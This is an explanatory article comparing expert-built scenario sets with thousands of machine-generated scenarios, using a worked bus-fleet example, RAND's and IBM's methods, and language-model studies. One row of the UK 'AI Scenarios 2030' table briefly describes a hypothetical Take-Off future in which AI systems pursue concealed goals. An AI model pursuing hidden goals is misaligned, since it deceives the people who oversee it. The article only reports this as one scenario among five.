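# Generating thousands of future scenarios with AI: gains and losses compared with expert-built scenarios

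## What scenario planning is and how experts build scenarios

Scenario planning is a way for an organisation to prepare for several possible futures instead of one expected future. A scenario describes how the present could develop into a particular future, without predicting that it will. Companies, armed forces and governments use the method for decisions whose results arrive slowly, such as where to build a refinery or how to regulate a technology that is still changing. The scenarios that an exercise gives its users are called a scenario set. A set normally holds three to five scenarios, which people usually write after meeting in workshops. Simulations, search programs and AI systems that write text can now produce thousands, but whether that helps depends partly on the purpose of the original small set.

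### Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities

A hypothetical bus company with 200 diesel buses must decide whether to replace them all with battery buses. A forecast would give it one expected outcome, such as an 8 per cent fall in passenger numbers by 2040. A probability distribution would spread the chances over every outcome, with perhaps one chance in ten that numbers fall by more than 30 per cent. A scenario would describe a course of events in which large employers give up their city offices in 2029, the morning rush disappears, the buses run half empty, and the council cuts its subsidy.

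*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a UK Government Office for Science manual for civil servants, explains that forecasting models carry past trends forward. Users can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low results, but every run relies on the same view of how the whole system works, and that system may change over long periods. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) likewise says that running one forecast with oil at $20 a barrel and again at $40 does not produce two scenarios in the full sense.

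Planners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Those who refuse argue that the figures look more precise than they are, and that readers focus on the most likely scenario and forget the rest. Those who attach them reply that readers will guess the odds anyway, and that others can at least check a stated estimate. Either way, a detailed scenario is never very likely. If a scenario contains twenty independent events, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all twenty happen is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to read a scenario as representing a group of similar futures than as a prediction of exactly what will happen.

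### From Herman Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin, including by accident, to expose wishful thinking in military plans. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which applied the method to society at large and brought the word "scenario" into planning.

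The famous business example of scenario planning is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. *Scenarios* (Pierre Wack, 1985) is the source of much of what people repeat about it, and is Wack's account of his own work. Wack was a planner at Shell's French subsidiary when company studies began to suggest that oil would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. He tried Kahn's approach on France, combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would loosen its oil rules, into four scenarios. They helped little, because he found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers responded the same way to a second set of four scenarios, finding the figures reasonable but being unable to act on them.

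Wack's team then switched to studying the oil-producing countries one by one, asking how much oil each had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the revenue, so those with the most oil had good reason to leave it in the ground. Wack called this a predetermined element, meaning an event that has already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. He compared it to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, whose water will reach the cities downstream days later.

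In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. The first family assumed a disruption of oil supply, which the planners dated to price negotiations due in 1975. The second assumed that enough oil would be available and described what that would take. In the second family, the "three-miracles" scenario required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their fields to suit their customers, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. The planners wrote it to show managers what would have to happen for their optimistic expectations to come true.

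Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. The 1973 set went further than the 1972 set by treating a steep rise in oil prices as certain, leaving open only its date, its size and how governments would respond. The embargo came that October, about two years before the date in the 1972 set. Wack later thought the 1972 set was clumsy and that six scenarios were "far too many". *Harvard Business Review* (2013) later wrote that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, and many practitioners believe the value of scenarios comes from taking part in the process.

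### The usual workshop, step by step

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field, reports that the two-by-two matrix has since become the default technique for consultants and organisations. The review credits the matrix to Wack, which is a little odd, since his own account treats crossing two uncertainties as a disappointing first attempt. Still, the matrix is practical, because a group can learn it in an afternoon and it fixes the number of scenarios in advance. Here is how it would work for the bus company.

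1. **Name the decision.** The company asks whether to replace all 200 buses by 2030, and picks 2040 as the year to look at. The Government Office for Science generally recommends looking at least ten to twenty years ahead.
2. **List the drivers.** A driver is an uncertain factor whose different values tell one scenario from another. Six or more people spend about two hours listing political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes, then place each on a chart by importance and certainty. The ageing of the city's population matters but is nearly certain, so it belongs in every story. Home working, electricity prices, road charges and battery life are both important and uncertain. The group should have at least ten such drivers.
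3. **Pick two.** The group restates each driver as a line between two opposite outcomes. In the timed plan in the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), participants sort these lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant in each. The sorting helps to stop them from choosing the same driver twice under different names. The bus company picks commuting (daily or rare) and electricity (cheap or dear compared with diesel).
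4. **Cross them.** Two drivers with two outcomes each give four cells.
5. **Write the stories.** Small groups move round the four cells, with fifteen minutes at each, and note how work, shopping or politics would differ from today. They give each future a name, and somebody writes up the notes afterwards.
6. **Test plans against them.** The company asks how each plan would do if each story came true.

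The last step might give the company a table like this one.

| Plan | Express (daily commuting, cheap power) | Toll Road (daily commuting, dear power) | Sunday Service (rare commuting, cheap power) | Night Bus (rare commuting, dear power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all 200 now | Good | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Replace 80, decide on the rest in 2032 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
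| Keep the diesel buses | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

The middle plan is robust, meaning that it performs acceptably in every scenario, although never well. A single forecast of daily commuting and cheap power would have led the company to the first plan, which does badly in two of the four scenarios.

### What counts as a good scenario

Practitioners usually judge a set of scenarios by five criteria. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning that a reader can see how the present might lead to it. It should be internally consistent, so if nobody commutes in Sunday Service, the city centre cannot also have record lunchtime trade from office workers. It should be relevant to the decision. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues warned in *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to have their intended effect on policy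 when their content is irrelevant. Each scenario should also challenge what its users already believe, and the scenarios should differ from one another in ways that could change the choice of plan.

Lists of criteria for judging scenarios vary. Önkal and Dhami, in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, scored completeness and transparency alongside plausibility, relevance and coherence. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that there is little research on how to judge scenario quality.

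The criteria can also conflict, especially plausibility and challenge. Wack reprinted a survey from early 1971 in which business executives expected inflation of about 4.5 per cent a year and only mild recessions for the rest of the decade. People with those expectations might well have rated an oil shock scenario as implausible, even though it was the one they most needed.

### A present-day set: the UK government's AI scenarios

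*AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, updates a set of scenarios that the office built in 2023 with the help of over 70 experts. For the 2023 set, staff chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other, discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, and had 13 left. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

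The 2026 set uses the same method with six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The office scores each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few jobs lost, most harms contained |
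| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many companies and countries compete, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People keep a hand in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | AI displaces many workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race, safety suffers, and AI systems pursue concealed goals |

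Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 on security and Open Frontier only 2. A department that considered only how capable AI will become would miss that difference.

The office does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. It generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, but acknowledges that high capability could go with low adoption, for instance if laws or costs limit use.

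### Why people want more than five

If each of *n* drivers can take *k* values, there are *k* to the power of *n* combinations. The bus company's two drivers with two values each give 2² = 4. Ten drivers with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. At the workshop's pace of fifteen minutes per cell, one group would need about 14,760 hours to cover them all, or about seven years of working days. The six five-point scales in the UK set allow 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, and the office wrote up five of them.

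These totals overstate the problem, because many combinations contradict themselves and many others would lead to the same choice of plan. But experts also drop plausible futures. A vote eliminated eight of the 13 combinations on the 2023 UK shortlist. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, described a similar loss when it built its own AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. It planned to group the surviving combinations into about ten types but ended with five scenarios. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it judged misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought such futures unlikely.

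Critics of workshops complain first that the scenarios are built on too few factors. The bus company's matrix has only two axes, so road charges and battery life are left out or added to the stories as afterthoughts. Critics also point to shared bias, which is harder for participants to notice. The vote in step 3 records what the people in the room think is important, and if they all manage buses, they may all overlook the same thing. The Government Office for Science warns organisers about groupthink and about participants who know too narrow a range of drivers of change, and advises bringing in outsiders.

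The complaint about cost applies to some exercises more than others. The basic sessions take a dozen people about a working day, while CFG's project took more than eight months. Expense is also one reason organisations rarely repeat the exercise, so their scenarios become outdated. According to figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that leading AI models could finish alone about half the time rose from four minutes to twelve hours between the two UK sets.

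Defenders of small sets reply, fairly, that people can keep only a few stories in mind while they argue about a plan. Wack's regret about his six scenarios supports this. But this is a reason to limit how many scenarios a group discusses, and it doesn't settle how many someone should examine first.

Large language models have made the stories easy to produce. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When the bus company asks one for a scenario about 2040, the software splits the request into short pieces of text and calculates how probable each possible next piece is. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the story is complete. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text, which includes many scenarios, news reports and novels, and from later training that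 rewards useful answers. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning first, search the web or run calculations. But unless someone connects the model to a simulation, the story isn't based on simulated passengers or power stations. A second request will usually produce a different text because the picks are random, but the model makes them from the same learned patterns.

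## How machines produce thousands of scenarios

Analysts were producing scenarios in bulk long before language models could write them. They ran simulations thousands of times, used computers to list the combinations of entries in a table, and used planning programs to search for chains of events. Anything that produces scenarios is a generator, including a group of people in a workshop. Software generators differ mainly in how much someone has to write down before the software can start, and that largely determines which scenarios it can produce.

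### Running a simulation many times

A simulation of the bus company would be a set of equations linking inputs such as passenger numbers and electricity prices to the company's costs. Most people would enter their best estimate for each input, run the model once and treat the answer as a forecast. Bankes argued in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) that this is safe only for models that people can check by experiment, such as digital wind tunnels.

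Bankes worked at RAND, and many of his examples came from war, where such checks are impossible. He described an imaginary Pentagon project whose staff try to make up for this by adding detail until the model has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Setting it up takes so long that they can run only a few cases. Critics keep finding unrealistic results, the project collapses, and work starts on a replacement.

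Bankes's alternative was exploratory modelling, which treats each run as an experiment that shows only what would follow if a set of assumptions were true. A single run is therefore worth very little. The analyst runs the model many times with different inputs, preferably alongside other models of the same problem, and looks for conclusions that hold across all the runs. Bankes expected the final product to be an argument that people could inspect. It might use model runs as some of its steps, or it might not mention a model at all.

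The analyst has to choose a sample of cases, because a model with many inputs has too many combinations to run them all. The sample needs more than the highest and lowest value of each input, since in some models a small change in the middle of a range leads to a very different outcome.

Latin hypercube sampling is a common way to choose the inputs for thousands of model runs. The analyst sets a lowest and highest value for each uncertain input. The software divides each range into as many equal slices as there will be runs and picks a random value from each slice. It then shuffles each input's values and assigns one to each run, so every slice of every input is used exactly once.

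Suppose the bus company wants four runs over three inputs. Passenger numbers in 2040 may be anywhere from 40 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher than today. Power for an electric bus may cost between 50 and 130 per cent as much as diesel for the same distance, and a battery may last 6 to 14 years. One possible draw is this:

| Run | Change in passengers | Cost of power relative to diesel | Battery life |
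|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31% | 98% | 12.9 years |
| 2 | −14% | 57% | 7.1 years |
| 3 | +2% | 121% | 10.6 years |
| 4 | +17% | 76% | 8.4 years |

A full grid with four values of each of the three inputs would take 4³ = 64 runs. These four runs cover every quarter of each range, but not every combination. The two runs with the most expensive power also have the longest-lasting batteries, so we can't see what happens when power is expensive and batteries wear out quickly. A thousand runs would leave much smaller gaps.

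The company then tests every plan in every run, and a very crude model is enough to show how. Say that a diesel bus uses £50,000 of fuel a year, that an electric bus needs a new £60,000 battery whenever the old one wears out, and that the company never runs more than 200 buses. The yearly gain from going electric is:

(electric buses in service × £50,000 × (1 − relative cost of power)) − (electric buses owned × £60,000 ÷ battery life)

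In run 1, passenger numbers fall by 31 per cent, so the company needs only 138 of its buses. If it has replaced all 200, it saves 138 × £50,000 × 0.02 = £138,000 on energy and spends 200 × £60,000 ÷ 12.9, or about £930,000, on batteries. It therefore loses about £0.8 million a year. The table below shows the same calculation for each plan and run, in millions of pounds a year. The figures for the plan to replace 80 buses exclude the effects of whatever the company decides in 2032.

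| Run | Replace all 200 | Replace 80 | Keep the diesel buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result of any plan in the same run. In run 2, for example, keeping the diesel buses costs nothing but has a regret of £2.0 million, because another plan gains that amount. Replacing 80 buses is never the best plan, but its largest regret is smaller than the largest regret of either other plan.

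A real exercise looks much the same but has more rows. A thousand runs for each of three plans produce 3,000 rows. Each row is a list of numbers, so anyone who wants a story has to write it.

Drawing the sample also involves assumptions. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) gave uncertain prices and demands lower and upper bounds, treated every value in between as equally likely, and assumed that the inputs were independent. It then computed the best energy system for each scenario, whereas the bus company tested a fixed list of plans. Assuming independence keeps the sampling simple, but real inputs often move together. If high oil prices tend to raise electricity prices, independent sampling will produce too many scenarios in which only one of the two is expensive.

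*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explores active learning, in which software uses the results so far to select the next runs, so analysts don't have to choose them all in advance. The paper argues that a sparse sample may contain too few cases to support a statistical conclusion, while each extra run takes computing time.

### RAND's hundred-year test

RAND built a planning method, robust decision making, on top of exploratory modelling. Lempert, Popper and Bankes demonstrated it in 2003 in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which recommends considering "hundreds to millions" of scenarios. The analyst starts by filling in four lists:

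- uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control (X)
- actions they could take soon, or levers (L)
- relationships that connect uncertainties and actions to results (R)
- measures of how good the results are (M)

RAND counts each combination of a plan and a guess about how the world works as a scenario, so the same future is counted once for every plan. This explains some of the very large totals.

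The trial question was how the world could keep developing through the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. The team rejected several detailed, widely used models because none could produce a wide enough range of futures, and adapted a simple one, Wonderland. Their version divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South and tracks income, births and deaths, and the state of the environment. Pollution does lasting damage once it passes a threshold, which the decision-makers in the model can't see until pollution has crossed it. The model has 43 uncertain inputs. The team allowed only input values that let the model reproduce past trends and a range of forecasts.

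They scored each run on four measures, which differed in whether they included the environment and whether they included the South. To give a sense of scale, they applied one of the measures, based on world income and life expectancy, to history. The twentieth century as a whole scored 2.1 per cent a year, while the 1930s and 1940s, the decades of depression and world war, scored less than 1 per cent. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between the twentieth century and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s.

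The most promising plan set ten-year targets for pollution and adjusted policy every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. The team then asked RAND experts, standing in for the parties to the debate, to imagine surprises that would break with current trends. The team added those surprises to the model and tested the plan again. The computer couldn't have done this step alone because it couldn't generate surprises that weren't already in the equations.

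RAND didn't offer the result as policy advice. The analysis began with one possible action, a pollution tax, but governments have many others.

### Listing every combination

Many planning questions have no usable model. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) reports two experiments, one starting from a reasonable but untested model and the other from only a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another. The list came from one analyst's thinking and a group brainstorm. RAND concluded that massive scenario generation could widen what planners recognise as possible, but the methods needed much more development.

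Morphological analysis also begins with a list. The analyst writes down several possible values for each driver, and the software lists every way of choosing one value from each. The UK government's 32 combinations and CFG's 512 were small examples of the same idea. The bus company's table might look like this:

| Driver | Possible values in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Commuting | Daily, two or three days a week, rare |
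| Power compared with diesel | Cheap, similar, dear |
| Road charges | None, city centre only, whole city |
| Battery life | Short, long |
| Council subsidy | Cut, unchanged, raised |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 combinations. A laptop can list them all in well under a second. Each one is a row of labels such as "rare commuting, cheap power, no road charges, long battery life, raised subsidy".

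A group in a workshop might never have considered the row in which a council pays more for buses that fewer people use. A council might do so if the remaining passengers were mostly old or poor and it had come to see the buses as a social service. Listing every combination forces somebody to look at such cases, or at least to reject them on purpose. It also produces a lot of nonsense, so analysts usually then remove the combinations that contradict themselves.

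A bigger weakness is that each row describes 2040 without explaining how the city got there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) criticizes morphological analysis for returning an end state instead of a sequence of events. The sequence can change the decision even when two histories end in the same row of the table. If the council cuts the subsidy in 2028, the company may be unable to afford the electric buses that would have benefited from cheap power later, whereas if the council waits until 2036, the buses are already running.

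### Searching for chains of events

Automated planning produces the sequence as well. This branch of AI predates language models, and engineers use it for jobs such as directing warehouse robots. The programmer describes a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, effects, which become true afterwards, and usually a numerical cost. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, normally at the lowest total cost.

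To produce scenarios, the analyst replaces the robot's actions with events. The event "the council cuts the subsidy" might have the precondition that tax revenue has fallen, and its effect might allow the company to cancel routes. The program can find a great many sequences of events, each of which is a possible history.

IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor works this way. IBM Research promotes it for events that have never happened before, for which a statistical forecast would have little or no data. In *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues (2019) describe a five-step version that several teams at IBM tried out on business risks.

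1. Experts draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In one chain, high inflation weakens a currency, which helps exporters, which lowers the price of a commodity. Local businesses then make less profit, and IBM's clients invest less in its products. One risk expert and an assistant spent three months on the diagrams for the trial, in consultation with other experts. The full set had 670 links and 112 possible consequences for the business.
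2. The system asks experts how likely each link is and how much it would matter, on a scale of low, medium and high. It turns the answers into costs, and gives likely or serious links a low cost.
3. Software collects news reports and social media posts, and analysts pick the developments that they want the scenarios to explain.
4. The planner treats each link as an action and searches for the cheapest chains that lead to a consequence for the business. A chain may leave a development unexplained, at a penalty of five times the cost of a medium link. A much higher penalty would lead the planner into long and unlikely chains, and a much lower one would let it skip the news altogether.
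5. The software sorts the chains into groups and presents each group as a scenario.

The earlier *Scenario Planning for Enterprise Risk Management*, by Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, gives 1,000 as an example of how many chains the planner might return. The software then calculates their average cost and keeps only the chains whose cost is more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the costs vary) below that average.

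The sorting in step 5 uses a simple measure of similarity. For each chain, the software writes a 1 for every statement that was true at some point and a 0 for every statement that never was. The table shows how this would work for three short chains.

| Statement | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The currency falls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commodity prices fall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Local profits fall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
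| Clients invest less | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM reviews its prices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM can hire more cheaply | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The distance between two chains is the square root of the number of rows in which they differ. Chains A and B differ in two rows, so their distance is about 1.4. Chain C differs from each of them in four rows, a distance of 2, so the software groups A and B first. It keeps merging the closest groups, then picks, within limits the user sets, the number of groups that makes them most compact and best separated.

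Users see three to six scenarios, each with a written summary and a diagram of how its events connect. The system also lists leading indicators, which are events that come early in one scenario's chains but not in the others. A company can watch for these to see which scenario events are moving toward. In tests with the full set of diagrams, scenarios averaged between about 50 and 125 chains each.

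In those tests, the search also slowed quickly as developments were added. With 20 developments to explain, the planner took about a minute on average, and with 26 about four minutes. At 30 or more, some searches ran past the half-hour limit. With 26 developments, the top-ranked chain left about 17 unexplained. The researchers had chosen the developments at random, though, so many probably had little connection to one another.

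The teams in the trial reported that about 80 per cent of the scenarios identified consequences that affected their business directly or indirectly. This figure is less impressive because the planner only returns chains that end in a consequence for the business. Sohrabi and colleagues didn't collect detailed feedback on individual scenarios, and the teams had no earlier process to compare the system with. Teams whose business depended on frequent political and economic changes found the system more useful than teams in calmer conditions did. Users considered the diagrams essential because they showed why the system had produced a particular scenario.

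Drawing the causes and effects by hand remained slow. Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, automated most of this work with a language model that answers questions from a text. The user supplies a few risks and a collection of reports or book chapters, and the software uses the language model to find the causes and effects of each risk. People can then correct the resulting causal model, which may contain thousands of events. From a causal model of that size, the software's planner generates hundreds to thousands of chains of events, which the software groups, all within seconds. By 2021, IBM was running the system for more than 70 of its finance teams.

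An IBM client compared the system with experts. In four hours the software processed 293 documents and extracted 1,775 pairs of causes and consequences, while the experts processed 22 documents and found 34 pairs. The client estimated that a model and ten scenarios would take about 11 hours with the system and 3,800 person-hours without it. These figures measure speed. The software also found more pairs per document, about six compared with the experts' one and a half, but the published comparison doesn't show how many of the extra pairs were correct.

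IBM wanted the system to alert managers to unlikely but serious futures, but its search method partly works against this aim. The planner favors chains whose links experts already consider likely or important, so a chain of several unlikely links may not make the list, even if its outcome is very bad. Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid this in their planner by keeping every history that falls within a fixed limit on events, without ranking them.

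### Asking a language model

A language model can write scenarios from a prompt, without equations, a table or a list of events. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete. It described AI systems that teach each student individually, employers who care more about practical skills than degrees, and students who prefer short online courses. The researchers then asked how a business school could thrive in the future with AI teaching, and GPT-4 wrote a six-point plan. They judged the results to be about as good as an MBA student's and noted that a user can ask for any number of scenarios, although some eventually repeat.

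The easiest way to get thousands of scenarios is to send the same prompt thousands of times. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) started this way, on a small scale, in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. To study the harm AI could do through news and media, they asked GPT-4 ten times for a scenario about each of ten broad themes. Of the ten scenarios about well-being, nine dealt with mental harm, two with addiction, two with damage to reputations, and none with physical harm.

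The alternative is to vary the prompt systematically. The bus company could write one template and fill it with every combination of 12 triggering events, 9 parts of the city, 10 people or organisations whose point of view the story takes, and 3 dates. That makes 3,240 prompts. The result is a morphological table with a story for each row, and the analyst again decides what goes in the table. At 500 words and two minutes each, the stories would take 108 hours to read.

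Barnett and colleagues took this route for their main study, which tested whether scenarios could help people judge a law before it takes effect. They chose Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to be open about certain uses of AI. Their prompts drew on 50 specific harms from an earlier study in which people had written the scenarios. GPT-4 wrote three short stories about each harm, all set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50, told it that the law was in force, and had it rewrite each story, which produced 150 pairs of stories.

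Two of the researchers read the stories to check that each showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 of the 50 harms because GPT-4 couldn't depict them reliably, which left 117 pairs. Stories meant to be about accountability or attribution tended to revert to fake news, errors or bias. The model also failed to produce suitable stories about discrimination, and the researchers suspected its content moderation was the reason. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 was in early 2024, so these failures may no longer occur.

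The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States to rate the stories from 1 to 5. Each person read three pairs, and six people read each pair.

| What people rated | Average without the law | Change with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific the harm is to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | −0.03 |

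Rated severity fell more than average for harms to workers (0.63) and political harms (0.56). It did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion.

These numbers measure how people reacted to two stories, not how well the law would work. In one pair, an AI news generator invents a scandal that forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article is labeled as AI-generated, and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. A policymaker would mainly want to know whether real readers would do that, but GPT-4 made up their response. The raters also read the two versions one after the other, with a note that the second was a rewrite, which may have made small differences seem more important. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a first step before more expensive tests, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. An analyst can keep most of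 a story fixed, change one policy, and see where people expect a difference.

Analysts can also chain prompts, so that each answer goes into the next request. For the bus company, one prompt might ask for forty trends in city transport. Another would ask the model to merge them into eight drivers with three outcomes each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Ordinary code would then select combinations, and a further prompt would ask for a story about each. Unlike asking for the stories directly, this lets a person correct the list of drivers before the model writes any stories. But early mistakes carry over into later steps. If driverless taxis are missing from the forty trends, they will probably be missing from most of the stories too.

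A more elaborate approach is to simulate the people and organisations involved. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues placed characters run by language models in a small world resembling the video game *The Sims*. The characters behaved believably, alone and together. Csaszar and colleagues discuss simulated crowds, in which a language model answers questions as hundreds of different customers or voters. This produces an opinion poll rather than a sequence of events, which would require the simulated people to react to one another.

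The bus company might set up eight actors, including the council, the drivers' union, an electricity supplier and a taxi firm. Each gets a written role, some aims and a record of events so far. Each round stands for one year. The program prompts the language model for each actor's next action, then a referee decides the outcome and adds it to the record. The referee can be a person, a set of rules or another prompt. The record reaches 2040 after 14 rounds and forms one scenario.

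A thousand such histories would take 8 × 14 × 1,000 = 112,000 requests for the actors, and another 14,000 if the referee is also a language model. The analyst chooses the actors and the rules but not the plot, so the histories can develop in ways nobody planned. If the same model plays every part, though, the union leader and the head of the taxi firm may behave more alike than real ones would.

### What each generator cannot produce

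A simulation can't produce anything that its equations leave out. If the bus company's model has no taxis, a million runs won't include one in which driverless taxis take half the passengers. Wonderland leaves out education and scientific research, so RAND couldn't test whether investing in either would help. Bankes had warned that modellers tend to describe in detail whatever is easy to model and ignore the rest, which biases the results however many runs they do. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) includes a similar warning that varying a model's inputs doesn't "truly" explore structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the equations are right. Analysts can reduce the problem by using several models, or by asking people to suggest surprises and adding them, but then the new ideas come from people.

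A morphological table has the same limit, but it is easier to spot because anyone can read the table and notice that taxis are missing. A planner can't add an event to its list, though it can join events in ways that nobody had considered, and IBM's system connected diagrams that different experts could draw separately. Extracting events from documents makes the list much longer, but only with causes and effects that the software finds in existing writing. Since every chain in IBM's system must also end in a consequence for the business, the system can't produce a future in which a crisis doesn't affect the company.

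A language model could write about driverless taxis, a flood, a bus strike or the return of trams without anyone having listed them. But there is no list to inspect. If driverless taxis are missing from all 3,240 stories, the analyst may not notice, and can't tell whether the model's training made them improbable, the prompts steered the stories elsewhere, or the random picks happened to miss them. Barnett and colleagues could tell that physical harm was missing from their scenarios about well-being because it was on a list they already had, which was based on scenarios written by people.

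## How a large set is cut down to a usable one

Reading the bus company's 3,240 stories would take 108 hours, and its managers could discuss only a handful of them. Cutting the set to five would mean removing more than 99.8 per cent of it with a filter, which is any rule, program or person that decides which generated scenarios to keep. Most filters select scenarios for being consistent, different from one another, relevant to a decision or plausible. Every kind of filter also discards some scenarios that users would have wanted.

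### Removing contradictions

The UK government's staff looked for contradictions by comparing outcomes two at a time. This catches direct clashes but misses contradictions that arise only when several weak pressures combine. Cross-impact balance analysis, which the Stuttgart researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001 and published in 2006, adds up these pressures. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), Weimer-Jehle explains that experts judge whether each value of one driver would promote or restrict each value of another, usually with a whole number from −3 to +3. He recommends that the scores for one driver's alternatives add up to zero, because support for one outcome counts against the others.

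Suppose the bus company uses three drivers with three values each, which makes 27 combinations. It thinks that daily commuting clogs the roads and makes road charges more likely, that income from charges helps to pay for buses, and that a council will struggle to charge drivers while it is cutting bus services. It also thinks that neither charges nor the subsidy affects how often people go to the office, so any level of commuting passes. These are its scores:

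| If this is true | No charges | Centre only | Whole city | Subsidy cut | Subsidy unchanged | Subsidy raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily commuting | −2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Two or three days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare commuting | +2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| No charges | | | | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Centre only | | | | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Whole city | | | | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Subsidy cut | +1 | 0 | −1 | | | |
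| Subsidy unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Subsidy raised | −1 | 0 | +1 | | | |

To test a combination, the company adds up the rows for its three values. The combination passes if no driver has an alternative value with a higher total.

The combination of **daily commuting, whole-city charges and a raised subsidy** passes. For road charges, the rows for daily commuting and a raised subsidy add up to −3 for no charges, 0 for the centre only and +3 for the whole city, so whole-city charges have the highest total. For the subsidy, the rows for daily commuting and whole-city charges add up to −3, 0 and +3, and a raised subsidy has the highest total.

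The combination of **rare commuting, no charges and a raised subsidy** fails. Having no charges fits the road charge totals, which are +1, 0 and −1. But the subsidy totals are +3 for a cut, 0 for no change and −3 for a rise, and the combination assumes a rise, the least supported value.

Only four of the 27 combinations pass:

| | Commuting | Road charges | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daily | Whole city | Raised |
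| B | Two or three days | Whole city | Raised |
| C | Two or three days | None | Cut |
| D | Rare | None | Cut |

B and C have the same commuting but opposite policies, because charges and subsidies reinforce each other in both directions. Someone checking the table pair by pair could easily miss this.

The combination that failed could still happen if the council came to see the buses as a social service, an idea that nobody scored. If the company reversed its scores for the effect of rare commuting on the subsidy, this combination would pass and D would fail. The filter has also removed every future with charges in the centre only or an unchanged subsidy. It keeps only combinations that would hold steady, so it drops futures in which the city is halfway through a change in 2040.

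Real matrices can be much larger. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the state of the world in 2040. Its 11 drivers allow 4.05 million combinations, and the team made more than 1,800 judgements about how the drivers affect one another. Eleven combinations passed. Nine of these were so similar that the team treated them as one future of poverty, authoritarian rule and environmental decline. The other two were a general collapse and a much better world with strong democracies and less inequality.

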